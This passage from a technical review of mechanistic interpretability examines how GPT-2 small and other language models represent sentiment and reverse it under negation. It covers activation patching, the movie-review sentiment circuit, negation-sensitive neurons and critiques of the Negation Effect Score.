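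To test this behaviourally, a researcher can run the four-cell test with the negation before the adjective and again with it after, scoring the answer at the end of the prompt. "Good? Very much so" serves as a control for the second order. If the model passes only with "not good", it probably depends on a computation at the adjective. If it passes in both orders, it can reverse sentiment late, but it may still use a separate, earlier mechanism for "not good".

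### Where patching should work

A researcher runs two prompts that differ in one word, "The film was not bad" and "The film was so bad", each followed by the same neutral ending. The researcher then copies one activation at a time from the first prompt into the second and checks whether the final answer becomes more positive. The expected result depends on which mechanism reverses the sign.

| Mechanism | Sentiment activation at "bad" after "not" | What the researcher should copy |
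|---|---|---|
| Attention that depends on sentiment | Rises at the head | The head's output at "bad"; the part along the sentiment direction is enough |
| MLP neurons | Rises at the MLP | The head output that carries the mark, in full, or the MLP's output along the sentiment direction |
| Switched antonym head | Rises at the head | The head's attention pattern, or its output along the sentiment direction |
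| Suppression by later heads | Stays negative | The outputs of those heads at the final position |
| Construction in other directions | May stay negative | The full vector at "bad"; the part along the sentiment direction is not enough |

Copying a head's attention pattern into the "so bad" prompt can distinguish the two kinds of head that act at "bad". An antonym head attends to "bad" itself, so copying its pattern should be enough to reverse the word. A head that attends to "not" would attend to "so" in this prompt, because "so" is in the same position, and copying its pattern alone should have little effect.

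Copying the full vector at "bad" could work under either of the last two mechanisms, because the vector may contain a mark that stops later heads from attending to the word. Path patching can distinguish the two mechanisms. The patch should affect the output through the later heads' keys if they merely stop attending to "bad", and through their values if the vector contains a new meaning for the phrase.

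Another test isolates the MLPs. The researcher runs four matched prompts ("so good", "so bad", "not good" and "not bad") and forces every head to use the attention pattern from "not good". With fixed attention, heads only add up contributions from separate words, so they cannot produce an interaction. Apart from small effects of layer normalisation, any interaction must then come from the MLPs. The pattern should come from a negated prompt because a head that attends to "not" might ignore "so", and a pattern taken from a "so" prompt would then keep the head from carrying the negation mark.

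The direction of copying also matters. In a hypothetical AND circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, restoring one of two missing inputs has no effect, but removing either input from a working run breaks the result. Neuron A should behave this way, because it lacks both of its inputs in "so good" and supplying only one leaves it inactive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the same asymmetry and adds that removal also finds components whose effects add up, as in a penalty. Redundant mechanisms show the opposite pattern. If suppression and construction can each produce the right answer, removing one may change little, while adding either one to a prompt without negation should have a clear effect.

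Changing either the adjective or the negator changes the sign, and changing both restores it, so the reversal as a whole does not behave like an AND. "Not bad" and "so good" are both positive, so patching between them may show almost no change in the answer even if the negation circuit is working. Prompts that differ only in the negator avoid this problem. When the adjective comes first, one such pair is "Bad? Not at all" and "Bad? Very much so". The vectors at "Bad" are identical in the two prompts, so copying one into the other changes nothing, and any patch that changes the answer must be at "Not" or later.

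## The circuit traced on movie-review prompts

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes short movie reviews. Their prompts all follow the template introduced earlier:

"I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is"

The verb is "enjoyed", "loved", "liked", "appreciated" or "admired" in a positive review and "hated", "disliked" or "despised" in a negative one. The adjective and the verb always express the same sentiment, and no prompt contains a negator. The researchers wanted the simplest next-word task that would show some sensitivity to sentiment in the smallest models they tested.

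This simplicity limits what we can learn about negation from the circuit. A model can get every review right by copying the sentiment of the adjective, copying the sentiment of the verb, or adding the two, and none of these rules requires reversing a sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues found heads at the final "is" that attend directly to the adjective and verb and raise the scores of answers with the same sentiment. They also found an indirect route, in which earlier heads copy the sentiment to the second "movie" and later heads read it from there.

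### Tracing the nine heads

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment, they patched the direct path from each head to the final residual stream and measured how much this reduced the logit difference. Four heads (8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4) reached the researchers' 5% threshold.

They then looked at where these heads attend. A head can attend strongly to a token but copy almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero, so in some cases the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector. By this measure, heads 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4 attended most to the adjective and verb. Head 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie", and 9.2 also attended to it.

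"Movie" has no sentiment of its own and is the same word in every prompt, so if head 8.5 gets sentiment from that position, an earlier component must have put it there. To find that component, Tigges and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into 8.5 and 9.2, and identified heads 7.1 and 7.5. At the second "movie", both attend mainly to the adjective and verb. Patching 7.1 through the two later heads shifted the logit difference by 7%, and patching 7.5 shifted it by 4%. The researchers did not find this effect at other positions, so they call the second "movie" a summary position.

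These effects are modest, and the 4% for head 7.5 is below the threshold used at the output. Lower thresholds, which the paper does not specify, added heads 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9, which behave in the same ways but matter less.

| Role | Heads | Attend mainly to | Write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Adjective and verb | Second "movie" |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | Second "movie" | Final "is" |
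| Mixed reader | 9.2 | Adjective, verb and second "movie" | Final "is" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Adjective and verb | Final "is" |

The layer order is consistent with this account. A head can use only the output of earlier layers, and the writers in layers 6 and 7 come before the summary readers in layers 8 and 9.

### Where the sentiment comes from

The most important result for negation is that the sentiment at the adjective and verb came from the words themselves, so no component had to reverse it on these prompts. Activation patching showed that the residual stream at these two words strongly affects the answer, but according to Tigges and colleagues, the answer did not depend on what any other component added there. Before the final "is", where the readers write, component outputs mattered only at the second "movie".

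This is unsurprising at the adjective, because two matched reviews are identical up to that point, so heads there can draw on the same earlier vectors in both. At the verb, a head could have brought in the adjective's sentiment, but the patching results showed no sign that this mattered.

GPT-2 small could therefore have a negation circuit that this search would miss. The idealised neurons A and B of the previous section both output zero for plain "good" and plain "bad", so patching between two plain reviews would replace zero with zero, even in a model that relied on these neurons for "not good".

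The result is also less certain for MLPs than for attention heads. Tigges and colleagues state it for all components, but they say their circuit work focused almost exclusively on attention heads, and they recommend further study of MLPs. Nguyen et al. (2026) studied a task that does require a model to reverse sentiment, though in response to an instruction to rewrite a text rather than a negator. They found a circuit with both MLP and attention layers.

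### How much the circuit explains

To validate the circuit, Tigges and colleagues patched its activations at the adjective and verb, first along the sentiment direction only and then along all directions.

| What they patched at the adjective and verb | Predictions flipped | Mean change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

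It may look odd that a 75% drop flips 97% of predictions, since a quantity that loses three quarters of its size still has the same sign. But here, as in the earlier patching results, 100% means a full reversal. If D is the original logit difference and D′ the patched one, then

change = (D − D′) / 2D

A change of 50% brings the logit difference, D′, to zero. At 54.8%, D′ is about −0.1D, just past zero, which fits a flip rate a little above half. At 75%, D′ is −0.5D, so the opposite answer has the higher logit, by half the original margin.

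The sentiment direction accounts for almost three quarters of the full patch's change in logit difference (54.8 out of 75). Other directions at the adjective and verb must account for the rest. One reason could be that the fitted direction only approximates the one the model uses. Adjectives also differ in more than how positive they are, so "boring" and "disgusting" might make different negative answers more likely. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction could split into several more specific sentiment features.

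Even the full patch falls 25 points short of a complete reversal. The researchers think they probably missed some of the circuitry, perhaps because the model spreads the work over many components with small effects. Another possible cause is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an intervention. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for names by ablating everything outside it. Tigges and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how well the nine heads would do without the model's other heads.

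The figure of 58.3% has a further weakness. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe how patching along one direction can change a model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose that an activation has two parts. The first is −1 for negative words and +1 for positive ones, but has no influence on the output. The second influences the output but is always 0 in normal text. A negative word is then (−1, 0) and a positive word is (1, 0). If the researcher patches from the positive word into the negative one along the diagonal between the two parts, the result is

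(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has switched on the second part, and the answer changes even though sentiment never takes this route in the unmodified model.

Nothing suggests that this happened in the movie-review experiment, and the patch along all directions avoids the problem at each position because it inserts a vector that the model produced. But the 58.3% alone does not prove that the heads normally read sentiment from this direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a claim about a circuit requires tests of the links between its parts. The path patching from 7.1 and 7.5 into 8.5 and 9.2 tests such links, so the evidence for a summary at "movie" does not depend on the fitted direction.

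### What the heads do with two sentiment words

The circuit shows that GPT-2 small can gather sentiment from two words, store it at a neutral word and use it several tokens later. A simplified formula for what the writers add at "movie" is

summary = a × s(adjective) + b × s(verb)

where a and b are positive. If both words are positive the summary is positive, and if both are negative it is negative. The prompts cannot reveal how a compares with b, because the two words always change together. A review such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I hated it" would pit them against each other, but the dataset has none.

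The formula adds up contributions from separate words, as the small classifiers that learned a penalty did. It has no term that changes the adjective's effect when a negator comes before it. If another component had already changed "good" from +2 to −1 after "not", the same heads could pass on the −1 with the same weights. Otherwise, they would pass on the +2.

The circuit may therefore serve as the output stage for negated reviews as well as plain ones. But GPT-2 small could equally well use different heads when a negator is present, and the movie-review experiments are consistent with both possibilities.

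### Summary positions in longer texts

How much models rely on summary positions matters for negation, because these positions come after the words they summarise and so can carry information about a negator that follows the sentiment word.

Tigges and colleagues studied this in Pythia-2.8b, using short stories about two characters who always have opposite attitudes. In one, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, and both are then invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the model should prefer "excited" to "nervous". If the last sentence is about Carl, it should prefer "nervous". The words "loves" and "hates" express the opposite attitudes, and the second verb in each sentence agrees with the first. The model therefore has to connect each attitude with the right person, but it doesn't have to reverse the sentiment of any word.

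In this circuit, the sentiment passes through two intermediate stops. Heads at the repeated name and at "feels" attend mainly to the comma after the relevant phrase, such as "Jack loves parties,". Later heads at the end of the prompt attend to the name and to "feels". Some heads do both, because heads in later layers can read what an earlier layer wrote at "feels".

To compare the effect of the commas with that of the words, the researchers swapped "loves" and "hates" between prompts and patched the value vectors. They froze the attention patterns so that the model could not stop attending to the patched tokens. Patching the phrases before the commas changed the logit difference by −38%, patching only the commas and full stops changed it by −37%, and patching all the value vectors changed it by −75%. About half of the effect therefore passed through punctuation. This share varies between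 models. In Mistral-7b, patching only the punctuation changed the logit difference by −100%, while patching the phrases before the commas changed it by only −16%.

The full stops also became more important when the researchers added distance by inserting irrelevant text after each statement of preference. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them, and this rose to 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

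Real sentences gave a similar result. On Treebank sentences that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas caused almost half of that loss, lowering accuracy to 82%, even though the researchers had not selected sentences in which commas followed sentiment phrases. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 for removing only the sentiment direction. Most of the information at commas that the model used for this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

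These tests do not separate negated phrases from plain ones. In "not good, but short", the model could reverse the sentiment at "good" and store the result at the comma, or it could combine "not" with "good" at the comma itself. The ablations would damage the answer in both cases.

### A circuit that prompts activate to different degrees

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, studied why models that represent sentiment consistently still give different answers when the wording of the instruction changes. They traced a sentiment circuit using sparse autoencoder features. They found that different prompts activated the circuit to different degrees, and suggest that weak activation may explain the wrong answers. Amplifying the circuit's features, without further training, improved results across several datasets, templates and languages.

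Negation is not among the conditions in the paper's abstract, so these gains are not evidence about reversal. The finding does affect how to interpret an error on a negated prompt. The model may have failed to reverse the sentiment, or it may have reversed it correctly but activated the circuit too weakly to use the result. Testing the same instruction on a prompt without negation helps distinguish the two, since weak activation should cause errors there as well. Amplification might also help distinguish them, because it should strengthen a correct but weak value, whereas it would only make a value with the wrong sign more influential.

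### Would a reversed value be ready in time?

The nine heads can handle "not good" correctly only if the model reverses the sign of "good" before they read it. GPT-2 small has layers 0 to 11, and a head in layer 6 reads the residual stream after layers 0 to 5 have written to it. If the model has finished reversing "good" by the end of layer 5, all the heads that read the adjective receive the new value.

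If the reversal happened later, heads in the circuit would receive opposite values. Suppose the MLP in layer 8 moves "good" from +2 to −1. By then, heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 have already copied a positive value to "movie", where 8.5 and 9.10 read it. Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read the adjective after the reversal and receive the negative value, while 9.2 reads both positions and receives both values. The prediction would then depend on which route was stronger, unless another component corrected the summary at "movie". Such a correction is possible because the second "movie" comes after "not", so a head can bring information about the negator there.

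Some evidence suggests that the reversal happens early. Tigges and colleagues plotted an example in which negated words such as "fail" change sign after a few layers. The neurons L3N1605 and L5N671, which respond to particular negated words, also write to the residual stream before layer 6.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, concludes instead that GPT-2 integrates negation and other context mainly in its late layers. The study used 8,000 pairs of sentences covering 14 kinds of change (15 in the results), including negations such as "nice" and "not nice". For each pair, Hatua patched activations from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the sentiment shifted. Simple negation had its largest effect at layer 11, and no kind of change peaked in layers 4 to 7. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39%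 and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

If that were true of the adjective's own sentiment, the summary writers would read it too early. But the experiment is weak evidence about when the sign changes. Hatua measured sentiment with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations. A patch at layer 11 acts just before the probe's input and can carry over the results of earlier computation, so its effect can be large even if the model reversed the word's sentiment much earlier.

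The experiment's other results support this explanation. Swapping a strongly positive word for a strongly negative one, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", also had its largest effect at layer 11. These pairs involve no negation, and in Hatua's separate tests of single words, the early layers were the most sensitive to such swaps. A peak at layer 11 therefore does not distinguish a late reversal from an early one whose result remains in the stream. The pairs labelled as double negation peaked at layer 1, but they also differ in plain sentiment words. In one pair, the endings are "actually decent" and "actually disappointing", so a model could tell the two apart without processing the negation.

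## The sign change at negated words in GPT-2 small

The first evidence for an early reversal comes from three short sentences that Tigges and colleagues gave to GPT-2 small: "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." They calculated each token's sentiment activation at the embedding and after each of the 12 layers, using the direction k-means had found after the first layer.

In the first couple of layers, "fail" and "doubt" are negative and "like" is positive. A few layers later, all three have changed sign. The text of the 2023 version mentions only words that become positive, and the revised version adds that "like" becomes negative. The changes to "fail" and "doubt" rule out a penalty, but they could come from a general upward drift. The change to "like" rules out that explanation too.

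Because the sentences formed a single prompt, "never" in the first sentence could in principle have affected "doubt" in the second. The researchers also ran the sentences separately and found an extremely similar pattern. The example is still an easy one, since each negator comes directly before the word it negates. (GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", so the token before "like" is "'t".)

The residual stream is a sum, so a change of sign has a definite cause. If s₁ is the sentiment activation of a word after the first layer and s₁₀ its value after the tenth, then

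s₁₀ = s₁ + (what the heads and MLPs in between add along the direction)

If "fail" goes from −2 to +1, the components in between must have added +3 in total. This holds whatever the direction means, but it doesn't identify the components or show that they would behave differently in "You always fail".

### The test on 27 prompts

To measure how common the reversal is, Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 similar examples and compared the negated word's sentiment activation after the first and tenth layers. They did this with five versions of the sentiment direction. Three of them, found with k-means, logistic regression and DAS, were also used on the movie reviews. The fourth, the mean difference, is the average vector for positive adjectives minus the average for negative ones. The fifth comes from PCA (principal component analysis), which finds the direction along which the adjectives' vectors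 vary most, without using labels.

| Direction | Words that changed sign | Out of 27 | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 27 | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 26 | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 26 | 69% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 24 | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 21 | 44% |

The sizes are harder to interpret than the counts. In the 2023 version, the size of a flip is "centered around the mean activation". The revision keeps only DAS, k-means and logistic regression, with the same percentages, but describes the size as relative to the initial sentiment activation. Neither version gives a formula, and at least three are possible:

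- (s₁ − s₁₀) / s₁, where a full reversal scores 200% and a word changes sign above 100%.
- (s₁ − s₁₀) / 2s₁, where a full reversal scores 100% and a word changes sign above 50%. The patching results for the movie reviews use this scale.
- −s₁₀ / s₁, where a full reversal scores 100% and a word changes sign above 0%.

The first formula cannot be right, because 26 of 27 words changed sign under k-means even though the median was only 69%. The second fits the three methods in the revision but not the mean difference, where 24 words changed sign with a median of 45%. Only the third fits all five rows, assuming the researchers measured signs and sizes from the same zero point. Under the third formula, a typical word that starts at −2 ends at about +1.4 under k-means and +2.1 under DAS. The k-means result would resemble the incomplete reversals in human ratings, while the DAS result would be slightly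 more than a full reversal.

An activation of zero may not correspond to neutral sentiment. For ordinary web text in GPT-2 small, k-means activations run from roughly −4 to 2, so neutral words may well score below zero. If they score −1, a word that falls from +1 to −0.5 has changed sign but is still more positive than a neutral word. Centring the activations on their mean would reduce this problem, which may be why the 2023 version mentions centring.

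Another reason for caution is that logistic regression and the mean difference give almost the same direction in the first layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their median flips are 86% and 45%. If the test used these first-layer directions, a tilt of about 8 degrees nearly halved the median flip. This is possible because the residual stream at layer 10 contains much besides sentiment. If it has a component of length 20 in the direction of the tilt, an 8-degree change shifts the sentiment activation by about 2.8. The sizes of the flips are therefore rough at best. The signs are less sensitive, although the number of words that change sign still varies from 21 to 27.

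### Does the negator cause the change?

Chance does not plausibly explain these counts. If each word were equally likely to end up on either side of zero, 26 or more changes out of 27 would occur about twice in ten million tests. Even 21 or more, the count for PCA being 21, would occur about three times in a thousand. But this calculation treats the words as independent, and a single cause unrelated to negation could have moved many of them together.

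The most obvious gap is that Tigges and colleagues had no matched control. They compared each negated word with itself at an earlier layer, not with the same word in a sentence without negation. They report no results for prompts such as "You always fail", so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened anyway. Neither version of the paper lists the 27 prompts or gives the number of positive and negative words. If nearly all the words were negative, a general upward drift between the two layers could explain most of the flips, though not the one at "like".

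The direction could also change its meaning between layers. For the layer-by-layer example, the researchers used K-means to find the direction after the first layer, then used it for all the later ones. If by layer 10 the model represented positive words at the end where negative words used to be, plain "fail" would turn positive and plain "like" negative, as in the example, even without a negator.

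This would be surprising, because later components would have to cancel the original values for ordinary words and write the opposite ones. The model still represents sentiment at layer 10, where k-means clusters sorted 92% of held-out adjectives correctly. But the researchers fitted new clusters at layer 10, so this result does not show that the first-layer direction keeps its meaning. Comparing the two layers' directions would help, and scores for plain sentences would settle the question for these words.

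The vector at "fail" represents that word and is also used to predict the next one. "You never fail to" often leads to praise, so a positive value at "fail" could partly reflect the positive words the model predicts will follow. The negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a small story model also acted on next-word predictions.

In the three-sentence example, the words change sign after only a few layers, well before the output, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The 27-prompt test compares only two layers, so it cannot show at which layer the sign changes. Layer 10 is at least a better endpoint than the final layer, where the k-means clusters failed.

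The result is only correlational, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. They did not patch the reversed value at a negated word, so the model's answer may depend on something else.

The result appears with all five fitting methods, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain it. Because one of the five is DAS, the direction is also less likely to be irrelevant to the model's output, at least in movie reviews.

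Agreement between the methods does not remove the need for a control, because the researchers fitted all five directions to the same few dozen adjectives and applied them to the same 27 prompts at the same two layers. Anything that moves plain words in the same way as negated ones would affect every row of the table. The methods are also not fully independent, since logistic regression and the mean difference give nearly identical directions.

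The test is good evidence that the sign usually changes at negated words. The negator probably causes the change, since "fail" and "like" move in opposite directions, but the published data don't establish this.

### Neurons that respond to negated words

Tigges and colleagues suspected that MLPs play a significant part in the reversal. The main text of the revision leaves this remark out, but both versions include an appendix on individual neurons, based on an analysis by Neel Nanda. A neuron with activation a and output vector o changes the sentiment activation by

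a × (o · d)

A neuron can affect sentiment strongly only if its output vector has a large component along d. Most neurons in GPT-2 small have output vectors nearly perpendicular to d, but a few have vectors that point much more strongly along or against it. Nanda looked up some of these neurons on Neuroscope, his website that shows the passages on which each neuron is most active.

| Neuron | Most active on |
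|---|---|
| L3N1605 | "hesitate" after a negator |
| L5N671 | Negative words after a contraction such as "didn't" or "doesn't" |
| L6N828 | Phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand" after something negative |
| L6N1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

L3N1605 and L5N671 are active at the negated word itself, where the reversal happens.

L6N828 and L6N1237 are active later in the sentence, on words that signal a contrast. A criticism is likely to follow "The food was not bad, but", so L6N1237 may help predict the next words instead of reversing "bad". It still has to respond to "not" and "bad" together, since praise would be likely to follow "The food was bad, but". Attention heads must have brought information about both words to the position of "but", either separately or already combined.

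None of the four neurons responds specifically to negated positive words. Neuron B does this in the two-neuron construction, and some part of GPT-2 small must do it if "don't" is what makes "like" negative. Such a neuron may exist, since the appendix gives only a few examples from the tails of the distribution. But the published examples cover only half of what is needed to reverse sentiment in both directions.

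### Tracing the "not hesitate" neuron

Nanda traced L3N1605 back through the network by comparing two prompts, "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate". He used direct attribution to split up the neuron's input, which, apart from layer normalisation, is the dot product of the stream at "hesitate" with a fixed vector w. The difference between the prompts is therefore

sum over components of w · (output after "not" − output after "always")

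Forty-eight heads and three MLPs write to the residual stream before the MLP in layer 3 reads it. The embedding adds nothing to the difference between the two prompts, because "hesitate" is the same word in the same position in both. Most of the difference came from heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and from MLP 2 (the MLP in layer 2).

Head 1.0 has the clearest role. It attends from "hesitate" to the previous token if that token is "not", but not if it is "always". It can therefore pass information about the negation to the word, as the head does in the two-neuron construction. Zhou and colleagues report a similar first step in Llama-3.1-8B, where early attention layers move "not" to the negated word.

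Nanda then split the contribution of MLP 2 into its individual neurons and found that only a few mattered. One was L2N1154, which generally activates on words such as "don't", "not" and "no". Its behaviour in the two prompts is less simple:

| | "I would not hesitate" | "I would always hesitate" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0, from "hesitate" | Attends to "not" | Does not attend to "always" |
| L2N1154 at the word before "hesitate" | Active | No activation reported |
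| L2N1154 at "hesitate" | Inactive | Active |
| L3N1605 at "hesitate" | More active | Less active |

L2N1154 detects negators, yet the second and third rows show it inactive on the negated "hesitate" and active on the plain one. It can still help L3N1605 distinguish the prompts if it inhibits L3N1605. Suppose that an active L2N1154 lowers the input to L3N1605 by 1. It then contributes −1 after "always" and 0 after "not", so the input is 1 higher on the negated prompt. The paper does not give the sign of this connection, but the contribution can favour the negated prompt only if the sign is negative.

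It is unclear why L2N1154 responds to plain "hesitate". The word may itself be close to a negator, since someone who hesitates does not act at once. "Fail" is similar. A preceding "not" would then cancel this negative sense, leaving nothing for L2N1154 to detect.

For L2N1154 to behave differently on the same word, the output of some head in layers 0 to 2 must differ between the two prompts. Head 1.0 is the obvious candidate, but direct attribution cannot confirm this because it counts only what each component writes itself. If head 1.0 silences L2N1154, the effect is attributed to MLP 2. Head 1.0's total influence on L3N1605 could therefore be larger or smaller than its direct contribution.

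Another route may run through heads 3.10 and 3.11. L2N1154 is active on "not", so layer-3 heads could copy its output from there to "hesitate". This is a guess, because the appendix does not describe where these two heads attend.

### What the trace leaves open

The trace fits a model in which a head brings the negation to the word and MLP neurons combine the two. L3N1605 seems to need both a negator and "hesitate", which is the kind of AND that the two-neuron construction relies on. But the comparison between "not" and "always" kept the verb fixed. Establishing an AND would also require measuring the neuron's activation with another verb, as in "I would not agree" and "I would always agree". Neuroscope's examples suggest that the neuron would stay inactive in both, but they include only the text that activates it most.

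A larger gap is that the trace does not show how much of the change in the sentiment activation of "hesitate" comes from L3N1605. It explains only why L3N1605 is more active in one prompt than in another. Direct attribution could also have measured this contribution, by splitting s₁₀ − s₁ into the contributions of individual neurons, but neither version of the paper reports such a calculation.

Even a large contribution from L3N1605 would not show that the reversal depends on it, because other neurons might have the same effect, or later ones might compensate if it were missing. Removing L3N1605 and checking whether "hesitate" still changes sign would test this, but Tigges and colleagues report no such test. They call their examples anecdotal, which suits the evidence better than their other statement that these neurons seem to play a critical role in how the model updates sentiment after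 a negation. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), a later study of the same model, did not exhaustively trace paths through the MLPs either.

### Are single neurons the right unit?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as accurate as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers had considered neurons unsuitable for tracing because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they used autoencoder features instead.

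Their main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does" and not "do". The researchers scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, using 300 pairs of prompts, and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by replacing activations with their averages. If m is the logit difference, two measures show how well the circuit works:

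faithfulness = [m(only the circuit intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing intact)]

completeness = [m(all but the circuit intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing intact)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness because it does the whole task alone, and 0 for completeness because nothing outside it can do the task. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 scored nearly perfectly on both measures.

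Arora and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier neuron circuits partly to the choice of unit. Previous comparisons used the numbers in an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way to estimate each neuron's effect, which needs only one backward pass through the network, closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

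In a second study, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 similar questions.

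These results make Nanda's choice of neurons as the unit of analysis look more reasonable than it would have a few years ago. But Arora and colleagues used attribution to find candidate neurons and then intervened on them, and Nanda's analysis lacks that second step. If subject-verb agreement takes a hundred neurons or more, L3N1605 is probably a small part of whatever reverses sentiment, even for the word "hesitate".

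The findings may not carry over fully to GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues did their main tests on a much larger model that, unlike GPT-2, has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. They suggest that this design may allow more features without making the activations less sparse.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that imitates an MLP using learned features. Many of these features were close copies of single neurons, which supports using neurons as units. But the copies were most common in the later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of feature activations rose from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half from the middle of the model. This support is therefore weakest for neurons in early layers,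 such as L3N1605, which is in the fourth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, while its weaker activations are more mixed. Neuroscope shows the strongest activations, so "hesitate after a negator" may describe L3N1605 well when it activates most strongly but miss what else it does at lower levels.

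Neurons that detect a particular pair of words also seem to be rare. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The chosen feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the chosen neuron did so in almost none. GPT-2 small could still have a "not hesitate" neuron, because Nanda started from unusual neurons and looked for their triggers, rather than starting from phrases and looking for neurons. But the apparent rarity of such neurons makes L3N1605 a poor guide to how the model handles negation in general. L5N671 responds to many negative words, so it is a more promising neuron to remove first.

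## Interventions on negation in GPT-2 small, and the test still missing

Nanda's trace of "hesitate" suggests which components might matter, but he did not test them by intervention. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael and colleagues intervened on attention heads in GPT-2 small. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negator, and concluded that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 handle negation.

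The pairs follow eight templates, mostly about facts such as capitals, jobs, colours and the contents of containers. The template closest to sentiment is about what someone likes. None requires the model to judge whether something is good or bad, so even a sound result would show how GPT-2 small handles negators in general, and would be only indirect evidence of how it reverses sentiment.

### The Negation Effect Score

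Each pair supplies an affirmative prefix, a negated prefix and one target word. The paper gives no example of a target, but "A bird can" and "A bird cannot", both followed by "fly", would fit its description. The Negation Effect Score (NES) compares the target's probability after the two prefixes:

NES = log P(target | affirmative prefix) − log P(target | negated prefix)

A score of 0 means the negator makes no difference to the target, and a score of 1 means the target is about 2.7 times as likely after the affirmative prefix as after the negated one. Al Mofael and colleagues treat a negative score as correct and count every positive score as a failure.

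| Template | Mean NES | Median NES | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | 2.04 | 1.93 | 100% |
| Likes | 3.76 | 3.75 | 100% |
| Colour is | 0.99 | 1.02 | 86.28% |
| Is a (job) | 1.30 | 0.94 | 83.74% |
| Can (ability) | 0.96 | 0.33 | 60.28% |
| In (container) | 1.88 | 0.12 | 54.98% |
| Has (object) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 50.76% |
| Drives (vehicle) | −2.26 | −3.19 | 24.57% |

Some of the cases counted as failures are probably successes. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the negator, so they end in the same word. If the affirmative sentence is "The capital of France is Paris", the target is "Paris", and a model that handles negation correctly should make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not", which gives a positive score. For "likes", the mean score of 3.76 means that the negator typically makes the target about 43 times less likely. This is a strong response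 to negation, yet the paper counts every "likes" case as a failure. A negative score is the right standard only for targets that fit the negated sentence better, such as "London". The researchers do add that GPT-2 may produce many reasonable continuations despite a positive score.

The score also mixes two effects. Writing Z for the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary, the log-probability of a word is its logit minus log Z. With subscripts a and n for the affirmative and negated prefixes,

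NES(t) = [logit_a(t) − logit_n(t)] − [log Z_a − log Z_n]

The second bracket is the same for every target. After "is not", words such as "only" and "a" become likely and take probability away from every city, whatever the model knows about France. Comparing two targets removes this effect:

NES(Paris) − NES(London) = [logit_a(Paris) − logit_a(London)] − [logit_n(Paris) − logit_n(London)]

This is the interaction from the four-cell test, with two answers in place of two adjectives. Zhou and colleagues make the same comparison and count a relative fall in the affirmative answer as sensitivity to negation, while NES treats it the opposite way.

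### Ablating and "rescuing" the heads

Al Mofael and colleagues used only the template about abilities for their interventions. They took 268 pairs for each of five negators ("never", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" and "can't"), used 938 of these pairs to identify the important heads and kept the other 402 for testing. They had also set aside pairs about capitals and jobs to see whether the same heads mattered there, but they report no results for those pairs.

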